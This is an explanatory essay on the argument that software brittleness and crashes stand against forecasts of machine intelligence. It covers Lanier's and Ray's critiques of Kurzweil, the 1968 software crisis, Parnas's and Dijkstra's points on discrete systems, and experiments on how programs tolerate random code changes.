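# Software Brittleness and Crashes as an Argument Against Machine Intelligence

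## What is the objection, and what must one know about software to judge it?

The argument from software brittleness is an objection to forecasts that computers will soon match human intelligence. The objection is that an intelligent machine would need an enormous and complicated program, and enormous programs break down over small mistakes, so nobody should count on anyone writing such a program, or on its working for long, however fast computers become. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made the argument in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). Thomas Ray, a zoologist who also experimented with programs that evolve, made it around the same time in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*.

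Both were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The computing speed that a given sum of money buys had grown exponentially for about a century, and Kurzweil projected that growth forward. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), his reply to Lanier, he expected $1,000 to buy hardware able to emulate a human brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030. He kept nearly the same dates in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), where he estimated the brain's processing power at 20 million billion calculations per second and predicted the software for 2029.

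Meanwhile, desktop computers froze and crashed so often that people joked about it. In Lanier's joke, superintelligent robots are about to wipe out humanity when a crash of Microsoft's Windows operating system saves us.

Ray and Kurzweil disagreed about the software, but they agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ray accepted that computing power would someday match the brain's, and Kurzweil accepted that computing power alone would not make a machine intelligent.

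### Programs, faults and crashes

A program is text that a programmer writes in a programming language. Another program, usually a compiler, translates the text into simple instructions, which the processor carries out one after another. An instruction might fetch a number from memory, add another number to it, store the result, or compare two numbers and jump to a different instruction if they are equal. Nothing in the processor represents what the program is for, so it carries out a mistaken instruction exactly as it would a correct one.

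Suppose a school has a program that works out the average mark of each class by adding up the marks and dividing by the number of pupils. The programmer never thought of a class with no pupils, so the program has contained a mistake from the start, but it works for years because every class has some. Then a secretary sets up an empty class, the program tries to divide by zero, and the operating system (the program that runs all the others) shuts it down.

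If the programmer had instead divided by the number of desks in the room, the program would print a wrong average for any class with a spare desk. It would not crash, and perhaps nobody would notice.

Engineers have standard terms for these events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. The division by desks is a fault, and the wrong average it leaves in the computer's memory is an error. A failure occurs only if the program delivers that average to somebody. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, as the missing check for empty classes was until that August.

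Failures differ in kind as well as in seriousness. A crash is a failure in which the program stops running; the nearest term in Avižienis and colleagues is "halt failure". The wrong average is a content failure, and it is unsignalled because the program gives no warning. After a partial failure, a system continues in a degraded mode, with slow, limited or emergency service. A better school program would report "no marks yet" for the empty class and go on to the next one. This is an example of fault tolerance, which means designing a system to keep delivering its service even though it contains faults.

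So a program can contain many faults but seldom fail, and it can also fail often without ever crashing. The objection is most convincing where a small fault regularly causes a total failure, so anyone testing it has to examine how small faults lead to total failures, not just count mistakes.

Programmers usually measure a program's size in lines of code, meaning the lines of text in the version that people write. Ray observed that the largest programs of his day, operating systems and the control systems of telephone networks, already had tens of millions of lines, and he doubted that people could manage hundreds of millions or billions. The count roughly shows how much text people must write, read and keep consistent. It is a poor guide to difficulty, because the same task takes more lines in some languages than in others and some lines are much harder to get right.

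Figures from the 1960s show that a program's length is a poor measure of the work it takes to write. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the report of a 1968 conference, includes data from an engineer named Harr on the programs for an electronic telephone exchange, measured in "words" of finished program instead of lines. The programs that operated the exchange had 52,000 words and took 101 years of labour, or about 515 words per person per year. The compiler for the same project had 38,000 words and took 17 years of labour, or about 2,230 words per person per year. Each word of the operating programs therefore took more than four times as much work as a word of the compiler.

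### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in the mid-1960s that the number of transistors engineers could fit on a chip was doubling every 12 months. In the mid-1970s he revised the figure to about 24 months. This observed trend is Moore's law in the narrow sense. People also use the name more loosely for the growth of computing speed per dollar, which Kurzweil thought was the better measure to track in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and other kinds of hardware to continue the trend.

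Projected computer speed depends heavily on the doubling time. If speed doubles every $d$ years, it grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ in $t$ years. Over 30 years, doubling every two years gives a factor of about 33,000. Lanier used a doubling time of a year and a half, which gives a factor of about a million, and wrote that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in 30 years or so. Kurzweil's doubling every year gives a factor of about a billion.

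All of these numbers concern hardware. Ray pointed out that chips had gained power by packing in more components, not by becoming exponentially more complex in design, so the curve gave no reason to expect programs to grow in complexity at the same rate. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil himself estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold over the 30 years in which hardware improves a billionfold.

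I would not want to hang the objection on that gap alone, though.

 It leaves open how much program an intelligent machine needs, and how much of that program people have to write by hand.

### Two meanings of "brittle"

Lanier wrote that software "breaks before it bends", and he called this property brittleness, which gave the objection its key word. A brittle system fails completely when something is slightly wrong, as the school's program does over one empty class. The opposite is graceful degradation, in which a system gets gradually worse as damage or error grows, like a car that still drives with a worn tyre.

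Researchers in artificial intelligence had been using the same word for something else. An expert system is a program in which engineers have written a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. Such programs had a reputation for giving absurd answers just outside their subject. For example, a program with rules for treating infections in adults may recommend an adult's dose for a newborn, because no rule mentions newborns. The program has not crashed, and every instruction in it has run as its programmer intended, but it gives no sign that the case lies outside its rules.

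The objection of 2000 concerns the first meaning, programs that stop. The second, confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases, needs separate treatment because fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. An expert system with no programming errors, running on perfectly reliable hardware, would still give the newborn the adult's dose. Such mistakes became a concern again with the language models of the 2020s.

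Kurzweil's answer on this point drew on learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training rather than from rules that people wrote. In a neural network, the best-known kind, programmers write a fairly short program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, called weights. At the start the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. Training then repeats the same step many times. It feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the difference, and shifts it a little in that direction. The trained network may recognise faces although no programmer wrote a rule for doing so. Engineers can add billions of weights while adding hardly any lines of code, so Ray's measure of size does not apply. The network still depends on the written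 program, the operating system and the chips, and any of these can crash. Kurzweil, who worked with such methods himself, argued that they allow more complexity without the "brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems".

### The "software crisis" of 1968

The worry that hardware was advancing faster than software was by then more than thirty years old. In October 1968, NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty people who used computers, made them or taught computing to Garmisch, Germany. The organisers chose the title "software engineering" to be provocative, because they thought nobody yet built software with the kind of theory and discipline that other engineers relied on. One session covered reliability, and *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) traces that field partly to the meeting.

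Several remarks in Naur and Randell resemble Lanier's. Two participants, David and Fraser, found the fallibility of large software "seemingly unavoidable" and warned that a malfunction could cost lives. Opler expected errors to multiply, probably exponentially, as systems grew. Gill thought that hardware advances and commercial pressure had sometimes pushed a young technology past its limit. Some participants called the situation a "software crisis" or a "software gap".

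Others at the same meeting objected. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and said there was none in sorting or payroll programs and that the trouble was with large systems. Buxton remarked that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. The editors warned readers that a conference devoted to problems tends to understate a field's achievements.

Historians have since given the episode even less weight. In *Dijkstra's Crisis*, Haigh (2010) argues that "software crisis" came into common use mainly after 1972, when the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used it in his lecture for the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Haigh also found that 28 of the meeting's 53 full participants had contributed to the programming language Algol or its offshoots, and none was a manager responsible for ordinary corporate programs. Hellige (2006) calls the description of the crisis greatly exaggerated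 and notes that it was presented along with recipes for solving it. The meeting is therefore good evidence that capable people found very large, novel systems hard to build, but only weak evidence that software in general was failing.

The conference also prompted two lines of work that bear on the objection. According to Randell's *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* (2018), the discussions encouraged Dijkstra and others to look for ways to prove mathematically that a program contains no errors. Randell, who co-edited the conference report, instead looked for ways to design programs that people could rely on despite undiscovered bugs. If either approach works on a large scale, one can no longer argue that large programs contain mistakes and therefore break down.

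Looking back after fifty years, Randell also distinguished packaged software from large one-off systems, a difference that talk of a crisis had hidden. Packaged software often starts small, faces competition, and improves as thousands of customers find its faults. Some of it is now far better than the software that worried people in 1968. Large one-off systems, which a contractor builds for a single client and tries to complete at the first attempt, still fail in the same ways they did then. Ray's doubts about billion-line programs are more persuasive if an intelligent machine has to be built as a large one-off system.

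### Impossible, late or unreliable

People who cite software crashes as an argument against machine intelligence may be arguing for any of three conclusions, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

The boldest conclusion is that machine intelligence is impossible, which a single intelligent machine would refute. An argument from crashes to this conclusion must show that large software is brittle by nature, not just because of how people happened to write it, and that intelligence requires brittle software. Ray came near this conclusion when he wrote that there was no evidence that people would ever be able to design and build intelligent software. But the lack of such evidence in 2000 is not evidence that it can't be done, and Ray described himself as ambivalent about whether artificial intelligence would emerge.

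A more cautious critic can argue that machine intelligence will come late. This argument requires only that software improve more slowly than hardware and that intelligence have to wait for the software. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". That qualification matters because a new method of making software would remove the objection even if old programs still crashed. Lateness must also be measured against a predicted date, and Kurzweil gave 2020 for the hardware and 2029 or 2030 for the software.

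The remaining conclusion is that intelligent machines will be unreliable when they come. They could still arrive by Kurzweil's dates, or even earlier. Lanier imagined a future in which hardware keeps improving, software stays mediocre, and almost everyone alive is occupied with looking after computers, "a planet of helpdesks". He was describing ordinary software, but an intelligent machine could need just as much upkeep, even if it did brilliant work between breakdowns. To test whether intelligent machines are unreliable, one would count their failures in real use and record how much damage each failure did, whether the machine stopped or carried on with a wrong result, and how long people took to fix it.

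## What did Lanier and Ray argue?

The software argument is only part of *One Half a Manifesto*. Lanier wrote the essay against a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including that people are no more than patterns of information, that Darwin's theory accounts for all creativity, and that Moore's law will improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. Some of his colleagues concluded that computers would take over their own design in about 2020 and remake human life or end it. Lanier rejected all of these beliefs. He also thought the forecasters had confused ideal computers with real ones, an objection that readers could judge whatever they believed about consciousness or Darwin.

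### Ideal computers and real ones

Lanier argued that nobody knows how to build an ideal computer, the machine of mathematical theory that follows its program exactly, never runs out of memory, and has no older software to stay compatible with. Real computers "break for reasons that are not always analyzable", he wrote, and they are hard to improve, largely because new software has to fit in with old. If a mind is a kind of computation, then some program would produce one on an ideal computer, but Lanier disputed the inference that a real computer will do the same once it is fast enough.

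Speed does not close that gap, because somebody still has to write the program. Even if computers one day design their own successors, people have to write the software that starts the process, and Lanier saw no evidence that they could. He suspected his colleagues of relying on evolution instead, by varying programs at random, keeping the better ones, and repeating. He had enjoyed taking part in such research, but after more than a decade of work worldwide, he knew of some impressive isolated results and nothing that improved software in general.

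If anything, he thought software got worse as hardware improved, because programs grew slower and more bloated until they used up the new capacity. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases and networks. The first two exceptions are awkward for his argument against machine intelligence, because recognising speech and translating used to need a person.

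Lanier also had an objection that does not depend on brittleness. When a program fools a human judge into taking it for a person in Alan Turing's test, the computer may have become cleverer, or the judge may have become more stupid. He pointed to people who borrow money they do not need so that credit-rating programs will score them well. He expected a program to win the yearly Turing contest before long, but would not have accepted this as proof of intelligence. No machine could work well enough to disprove this objection, so the argument from brittleness cannot rely on it.

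### The laptop that took all night

Lanier's main example was a program that let him search his files by their contents. It first went through every file to build an index that made searches fast. This took about an hour on the laptop he owned around 1990. Ten years later, his laptop was far faster and held far more, but the indexing had to run overnight.

One of several causes Lanier gave is that a program's work often grows faster than its data. If a program needs about $n^p$ steps to process $n$ items, its running time changes by a factor of $g^p/s$ when the data grow by a factor of $g$ and the processor's speed by a factor of $s$. Lanier's doubling time of a year and a half makes a processor about 100 times faster after ten years. He gave no disk sizes, but if the data also grow 100-fold, a one-hour job still takes an hour with $p = 1$. With $p = 2$, as when a program compares every file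 with every other file, it takes 100 hours.

Building an index is much more efficient than that, however. Sorting $n$ entries takes roughly $n \log n$ steps, and going from a million entries to a hundred million raises the logarithm by only a third, so the hour becomes an hour and twenty minutes. Lanier wrote that doubling a problem usually makes it take a lot more than twice as long. That is true of many problems, but doubling the number of entries in an index makes sorting them take only slightly more than twice as long.

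His other explanation is better. The parts of a computer improve at different rates, and the capacity of his disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried data off them. If a disk holds 100 times as much but delivers it only ten times as fast, a full read that used to take an hour takes ten hours, about a night, however fast the processor is.

So the example supports Lanier's claim that hardware progress does not automatically make a task quicker, but it has little to do with brittleness. The program degraded gracefully, slowing as its load grew but still finishing by morning.

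Old code makes software brittle. As a program grows, more of it consists of pieces that earlier programmers wrote for other purposes, and more small incompatibilities appear where the pieces meet. Programmers could make later changes easier by planning ahead, but Lanier thought Moore's law left them less time to plan, because faster processors create pressure for new versions of the software.

Lanier gave a fuller example in *The Complexity Ceiling*, a 2002 book chapter, and Lewis (2018) retells it in *Phenotropic Programming?*. One team has simulated a heart and another a lung, and they want to connect the two programs. They agree on a protocol, a fixed set of rules for the messages the programs exchange. If the protocol lets the heart program report only each beat, and the lung team later needs to know how pressure rises during a beat, both teams must change their programs at the same time,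 as must everyone else who relies on the protocol. Lanier wrote that "thinking will stop." He expected everyone to leave the protocol alone, so the software would keep the medical ideas of the year the protocol was written.

Lanier's planet of helpdesks is the same problem on a global scale. He already saw signs of it in biotechnology, where laboratories were building useful but incompatible databases and tired researchers moved data between them by hand. He did not think this future was entirely bad, and had argued elsewhere that it would at least give everyone a job.

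### Human error, or the nature of software?

Lanier then asked whether software is inherently unwieldy or only unwieldy because people make mistakes. He wrote that if forecasts like Kurzweil's had any credibility, this was the most important question about the future of mankind.

Lanier left the question open, but offered an analogy in favour of the gloomier answer. If one thinks of species as programs, nature has a software crisis too, because evolution has never made large changes quickly. Bacteria soon become resistant to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Lanier called this support "metaphorical", and it is weak even as a metaphor, because slowness is a different defect from brittleness. Evolution also eventually produced intelligent animals, so the comparison suggests at most that machine intelligence will come late.

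By 2003 Lanier was leaning towards a human mistake as the cause of brittleness. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*, he traced it to the founders of computer science, who had thought of information as signals travelling down a wire. Such a signal means nothing until sender and receiver have agreed on a protocol, and programmers later built the insides of programs the same way, from parts that exchange messages and must match exactly. Lanier called this explanation speculation. The historian George Dyson objected, in a comment that Lewis reprints, that Turing, von Neumann and Wiener had been deeply interested in designs that work by probability, and he blamed their successors instead.

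A mistake of this kind can be undone, whoever was to blame. Lanier proposed a different way of joining the parts of a program, which he called phenotropic, and hoped it would allow larger and more reliable programs. His hope implies that he did not think all software was brittle by nature.

### How large can a program get?

The 2003 essay describes "a macabre parody of Moore's Law", in which the cost of giant software projects, their delays, the share abandoned and the losses from unexpected faults were all rising steeply. Lanier cited no figures. He was more persuasive about why computer scientists might underestimate the problem. They learn on small programs, which work. In the 1960s Ivan Sutherland, then a student, wrote the pioneering drawing program Sketchpad by himself, and by the 1970s children were writing little graphics programs. People can't learn from writing such programs what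 happens when a program becomes too large for one person to know.

Lanier also doubted that adding error checks would make large programs reliable. The internet's transmission software resends data when some of it seems to be missing, but this works because engineers can assume the checking code is correct. In a large program, the checking code probably contains faults too, so it would need its own checks.

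*The Complexity Ceiling* put the limit on software complexity at what engineers can explicitly analyse and manage, and said that software had already reached it. In *How much can we handle?*, Lanier (2002) complained that computers kept getting bigger but people could not write software complicated enough to take advantage of them.

In a January 2003 interview on the Java website of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, Lanier predicted a limit on the size of programs. He was quoted as saying that, without a different way of thinking about and creating software, people would not be writing "programs bigger than about 10 million lines of code", however fast processors became. Sky Lemon (2003) posted the sentence on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, and many readers there attacked it.

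The critics had good reason to object, since Windows XP, already on sale, had 45 million lines according to *Why Software Is So Bad*, and Ray had said the largest programs had tens of millions. On his own website, Lanier conceded that the critics were "absolutely correct". He said he had missed the wrong number when checking the interview and that it "should clearly have been higher", though he thought the value unimportant to the idea. He did not give the correct number there. Workbench's *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch* gives the limit as 30 million, perhaps from a corrected version of the interview, but Windows XP had exceeded that too.

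The value of the ceiling matters more than Lanier acknowledged. Without a figure, nobody can tell when programmers should have reached the ceiling, and each larger program shows only that the ceiling was higher than people thought.

One Slashdot reader raised the harder problem of what counts as one program. Linking two programs of 10 million lines, the reader wrote, gives you a program of 20 million. Another reader pointed out that programmers already wrote applications on top of operating systems and databases without having to think about the code underneath. Lanier could answer that the incompatibilities he describes arise exactly where such pieces meet. But if engineers can keep the pieces separate enough, the total number of lines is a poor measure of how much any one person has to understand.

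### Ray: power is not performance

In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray mainly argued against Kurzweil's idea that engineers could scan a human brain and copy it into a computer, connection by connection. The essay appeared in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a 2002 collection of writing by Kurzweil and his critics. Ray argued that a brain works through chemistry, including hormones that spread through the blood and gases that diffuse between cells, and that a copy in metal and silicon could not work in the same way. Even to copy a brain, engineers would first have to understand what each part does and then invent an electronic substitute for it.

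The software argument starts from a distinction that Ray accused others of blurring. A machine may match the brain's computing power, measured in operations per second. It may match human intelligence in performance, meaning what it can do. Or it may think the way people do. Ray accepted that machines would reach the brain's computing power, and he was sure that none would think as people do. He doubted that they would match human performance, because that depends on how software organises the machine's operations.

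He based his doubts about billion-line programs on the "alarming failure rates" of satellites, telescopes, space shuttles, interplanetary probes, the Pentium chip and operating systems, although each is much simpler than a living organism. He took these failures as a sign that engineers were nearing the limit of what they could design by conventional means. To keep pace with hardware, they would have to go one, two or more orders of magnitude further.

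Ray gave no failure rates. Calculating a rate requires a count of failures and a count of attempts, and showing that things are getting worse requires the same counts for an earlier period. A list of well-known failures provides neither count, and it could grow simply because people were launching more probes and writing more programs. The items on the list also differ greatly. The Pentium's fault, for example, was a hardware flaw that made it return slightly wrong answers to certain divisions but did not stop the machine.

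Ray's conclusion was cautious, though. He called the human ability to create anything as complex as a mind "completely unproven and absolutely uncertain", and he objected to Kurzweil's certainty. Evolution had already produced minds without a designer, and Ray hoped it might do so in computers. He proposed setting aside spare computer time around the world as a kind of nature reserve where programs could evolve freely. He admitted that the programs people had evolved so far contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Nobody knew whether evolution in computers would come close to evolution in nature or fall ten orders of magnitude short.

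### Others who doubted the software

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to popularise the "singularity", his name for the point at which technology produces beings that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) offered one plausible explanation for why it might not arrive: people never work out how to "do the software". In this scenario, projects meant to exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system brings a dozen to the same place at once. By 2040, elderly former computer enthusiasts wander about asking where the singularity is.

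Vinge argued, as neither Lanier nor Ray had, that software failure could end Moore's law before chips reach a physical limit. If nobody can write software that makes good use of faster chips, customers stop paying for them and manufacturers slow down. This scenario is easier to test than Lanier's ceiling because demand for advanced chips would fall along the way. Vinge did not expect it to happen and still regarded the singularity as the most likely future short of a catastrophe. In an earlier essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he had allowed for software trouble by predicting many false starts, with intelligent machines appearing only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

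Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, that the singularity Kurzweil was predicting for 2045 was much further off. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that the necessary software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They thought that neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's date. They expected it to slow down instead, because the more scientists learn about something as intricate as the brain, the more they find to explain. They called this the "complexity brake". *Existential risk from AI* quotes a passage in which they supposed that a singularity might happen one day but would be "a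 very long time coming".

Allen and Greaves therefore reach a conclusion close to Lanier's for a different reason. They argue that nobody knows what the program should do, which would still be a problem if computers never crashed. A method that produced intelligent behaviour without anyone first understanding the brain would solve their problem but not Lanier's.

### The argument in steps

Put together from Lanier and Ray, the argument runs as follows.

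1. An intelligent machine needs a very large and complicated program.
2. The larger a program is, the more fragile it becomes.
3. No known method of making software offsets this growing fragility.
4. Therefore, faster hardware will not deliver machine intelligence.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, since somebody could find such a method next year, and both men left room for that.

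A program can become more fragile as it grows and still be usable, so the argument also depends on how quickly fragility increases with size. Suppose that each block of a thousand lines has a chance $q$ of crashing the whole program on a given day, independently of the others. A program of $N$ blocks runs all day without crashing with probability $(1-q)^N$. If $q$ is one in a million, a program of 10 million lines crashes on about one day in a hundred, and a program of a billion lines crashes on about 63. Programmers could cancel the difference by making each block 100 times more reliable. Lanier, however, located much of the trouble between blocks, where old code meets new. A hundred times as many blocks makes about 10,000 times as many pairs, so if any two blocks can clash, programmers would have to make each pair about 10,000 times less likely to do so. The argument is much stronger if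 the risk of a crash grows with the number of pairs, but neither Lanier nor Ray offered measurements to show that it does.

Lanier and Ray offered even less on how large the program must be. Ray did not show that intelligence needs a billion lines, and Lanier never estimated the number. This left them open to an obvious objection from Kurzweil, who expected machines to learn most of what they needed.

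The two also disagreed about what goes wrong. Lanier blamed the way people make software, with parts that must match exactly, old code that nobody dares to change, and programmers in a hurry. These problems last as long as the software is in use. Ray blamed the limits of human designers, whether they are working on a program, a chip or a space probe. He could therefore put his hope in evolution, which has no designer, while Lanier would not count on it to write code. If very complex programs could develop without a designer, Ray's main doubt would be answered, but Lanier would still want to know how often they crashed and who would fix them.

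## Why can one small error bring down a large program?

Lanier and Ray insisted that large programs break over small mistakes, but they said little about why a program should be more fragile than a bridge. A bridge that carries a 10-tonne lorry and a 40-tonne lorry will also carry a 25-tonne lorry, because a little more weight only bends it a little more. So engineers can learn a lot about a bridge from a few tests.

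A program can pass tests on two values and fail on a value between them. Suppose a school has 300 pupils, and a program estimates the cost of each additional pupil by dividing the change in spending by the change in pupil numbers. A tester enters 290 pupils for next year, then 310, and gets a sensible answer both times. If the school enrols 300 again, the program divides by zero and crashes.

As with the empty class, the operating system shuts down the whole program, even if the rest of it is flawless. The crash can also happen far from the mistake. If one part of a program stores a wrong number and another part uses it an hour later as a position in memory, the crash happens in the second part, even though the code there is correct.

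### Continuous and discrete systems

In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, because he believed that nobody could make its software trustworthy. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he explained how software differs from other engineering. Most traditional engineering deals with continuous systems, in which a small change in the input always causes a small change in the output. As long as engineers keep each component within its normal range, the mathematics rules out hidden surprises.

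Discrete systems jump from one state to another with nothing in between. Before computers, such systems had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have far more, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Software has a huge number of states and little repetition. Even a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

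Parnas thought better technology would never remove this difference, though programmers could reduce its effects by dividing a program into small modules and analysing each one completely. Surprises would still come from the many conditions that arise when modules interact. Programmers could also use mathematical logic to reason about programs, but in 1985 the resulting expressions were often harder to understand than the programs.

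Parnas's verdict on missile defence also rested on problems that most software does not have. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, or repair it during that war. Parnas wrote that military software normally becomes reliable through changes made in the field, and that the armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to make those changes. His argument is therefore strongest against a large program that has to work the first time, and weaker against an intelligent machine that people could test and correct for years.

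Dijkstra made a similar point about testing in 1988, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. Someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range can reasonably expect it to drive all the nails in between. He argued that programs are different because changing a single bit, one 0 or 1 in the computer's memory, can have "the most drastic consequences". He added that small changes in computing would never reliably have small effects.

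Dijkstra (1992) answered a challenge to that "never" with a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. Suppose a computer stores a number in $n$ bits, and flipping any one bit changes the number by at most 1. Flipping at most $n$ bits turns any pattern into any other, so no two numbers can be more than $n$ apart. Thirty-two bits could then hold only the numbers from 0 to 32.

Ordinary binary notation can represent more than four billion numbers with the same 32 bits, but only because some bits count for far more than others. If a bank stores a balance in cents this way, flipping the lowest bit changes it by one cent and flipping the highest changes it by more than $21 million. Making every bit count equally would avoid this, but a number up to a million would then need a million bits instead of 20. Dijkstra therefore narrowed his "never" to mean as long as people refuse to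 accept that kind of inefficiency.

The proof shows only that some bits must be heavy. Seven of the 32 bits in the bank balance change it by less than a dollar when flipped. Dijkstra also remarked in passing that error correction does not essentially change the picture. But with error correction, a computer stores extra bits that let it detect and undo a single flip, so an accident has to hit several bits at once to do any harm. The worst case is as bad as before but much rarer, which matters for how often a machine will crash.

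Discontinuity explains why one mistake can do so much damage, but not why there are so many chances to make one in a large program. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks distinguished the essential complexity of software, which comes from the task, from accidental complexity, which comes from the tools. Pupils who leave in the middle of the year are part of the essential complexity of a school's program, because it has to deal with them whatever language it is written in. Reserving and releasing memory by hand is accidental complexity, because only some languages require it. Better tools can prevent many mistakes that come from accidental complexity, but programmers still have to handle all the special cases of the task. If people had to write down every case that an intelligent machine might meet, most of the complexity would be essential.

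### Multiplying the reliability of parts

The usual way to show how size makes a program fragile is to multiply the probabilities that its parts work. If all $n$ parts must work, each with probability $p$ independently of the others, the program works with probability $p^n$. If each part works 99.99 percent of the time, a program of 10,000 parts works 37 percent of the time, and one of 100,000 parts works 0.0045 percent of the time.

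The calculation is correct, but real programs may not meet its assumptions. One assumption is that parts fail independently, which is not always true. A team that misunderstands a rule may get it wrong in fifty places, and the resulting failures may then all happen on the same day when they might have happened on fifty different days. If failures cluster, a program in which every part is necessary works more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where all the parts work or fail together, the program works 99.99 percent of the time, however many parts it has.

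The formula leaves out clashes between parts, which have the opposite effect and which Lanier saw as the source of much of the trouble. Parnas recalled that a wrong combination of event sequences in the computers had once kept a space shuttle flight from starting.

The formula also assumes that the program needs every part to work. If a share $h$ of broken parts does no harm, the whole program works with probability $(1-(1-h)(1-p))^n$. Reasoning alone can't determine $h$, but researchers have tried to measure something close to it by damaging programs at random and counting how many still work.

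### What random changes do to programs

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) experimented on 22 programs, including simple sorting routines, a compression program and a web server. To make each altered version, they copied one statement to another place, deleted one, or swapped two, always in code that the program's tests ran. They did this both in the source code and in the low-level instructions that the compiler produced from it. They counted a change as neutral if the altered program still compiled and passed every test.

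On average, 36.8 percent of the changes were neutral, and the lowest figure for any of the 22 programs was 21.2 percent. Some neutral changes are easy to understand. For example, quicksort, a standard sorting method, divides a list into two parts and sorts each part. Swapping the instructions that sort the two parts gives a different program with the same result.

Weak tests could also make harmful changes look neutral, so Schulte and colleagues compared programs with good and bad tests. The share of neutral changes was 26.7 percent for the sorting routines, whose tests ran every instruction, and 29.8 percent for four programs with thousands of tests each. It was 43.7 percent for the everyday programs, whose tests ran only about 38 percent of their statements on average. Those tests probably missed some of the damage, so a figure below 30 percent is safer than the average. Still, more than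 a quarter of the changes were neutral even in the programs with good tests. The team also examined 35 neutral versions of bubble sort, another sorting routine, by hand, and all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, and ten changed internal values that never affected the output.

Bubble sort also shows that harmful changes rarely cause a crash. When the team altered the program, 84.8 percent of the versions compiled and ran without crashing, but only about 27 percent passed the full tests. More than half of the versions therefore ran but gave wrong output. Lanier's saying that software "breaks before it bends" does not describe this well. A user might prefer a crash, because it at least shows that something is wrong.

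Such experiments have limits. Schulte and colleagues conceded that a competent programmer could devise kinds of changes to produce almost any proportion of neutral ones. Random edits also differ from the mistakes people make. For example, a programmer who forgets that a class can be empty writes tidy code that works on every other class.

The average also applies to only one change at a time. If each change has a 36.8 percent chance of being harmless, independently of the others, a program has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five. The team produced working versions of a small sorting program that were 250 changes away from the original, but they discarded every harmful version along the way. This shows that there are a great many ways to write a working program, not that a program can survive 250 random changes.

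*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) also concludes that robustness to random changes is an inherent property of software, and examines which parts of a program tolerate them. This tolerance depends largely on what the program is for. *Correctness Attraction* (2016) tested ten programs by changing whole numbers inside them while they ran, without changing their code. Quicksort still gave the right answer after disturbances at most points, but MD5 usually did not. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and its designers deliberately made it sensitive so that the slightest change to the file would produce a different fingerprint.

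William Langdon and Justyna Petke made the boldest case against fragility in *Software is Not Fragile* (2017). They tried all simple changes to the code that ran in programs written in C, C++ and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. Up to 89 percent of the altered programs that compiled ran without error, and a few were better than the originals. This figure is a maximum, not an average, and it excludes changes that the compiler rejected, which Schulte and colleagues counted as failures. The two results are therefore closer than 89 and 37 percent suggest.

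Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, studied how the effect of a change can disappear. They generated ten random arithmetic expressions, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications nested hundreds of levels deep. They replaced a randomly chosen piece of each expression, then compared the results before and after for 1,001 inputs. In nine expressions, every result was identical. In the tenth, where the change was closest to the final output, 26 results differed, and only by tiny amounts.

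The effect disappears because arithmetic loses information. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 100 can't tell if they were 99 and 1 or 98 and 2. Rounding loses more information, since the number format in the experiment keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives 1. In one expression, the replacement changed the value at that point by about 1 on average. A multiplication two steps later reduced the difference to about 0.0001, and rounding in further operations gradually removed it.

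However, these expressions made it easy for errors to die out. All the constants and inputs lay between −1 and 1, so multiplication tended to shrink differences, and no value was used as a memory address. The expressions also weren't written for a purpose. A programmer who noticed that a calculation had no effect on the answer would normally delete it. Langdon and colleagues suggest that real software with many layers behaves in a similar way, but they acknowledge that testers looking at the output will not find a bug whose effects die out before reaching it.

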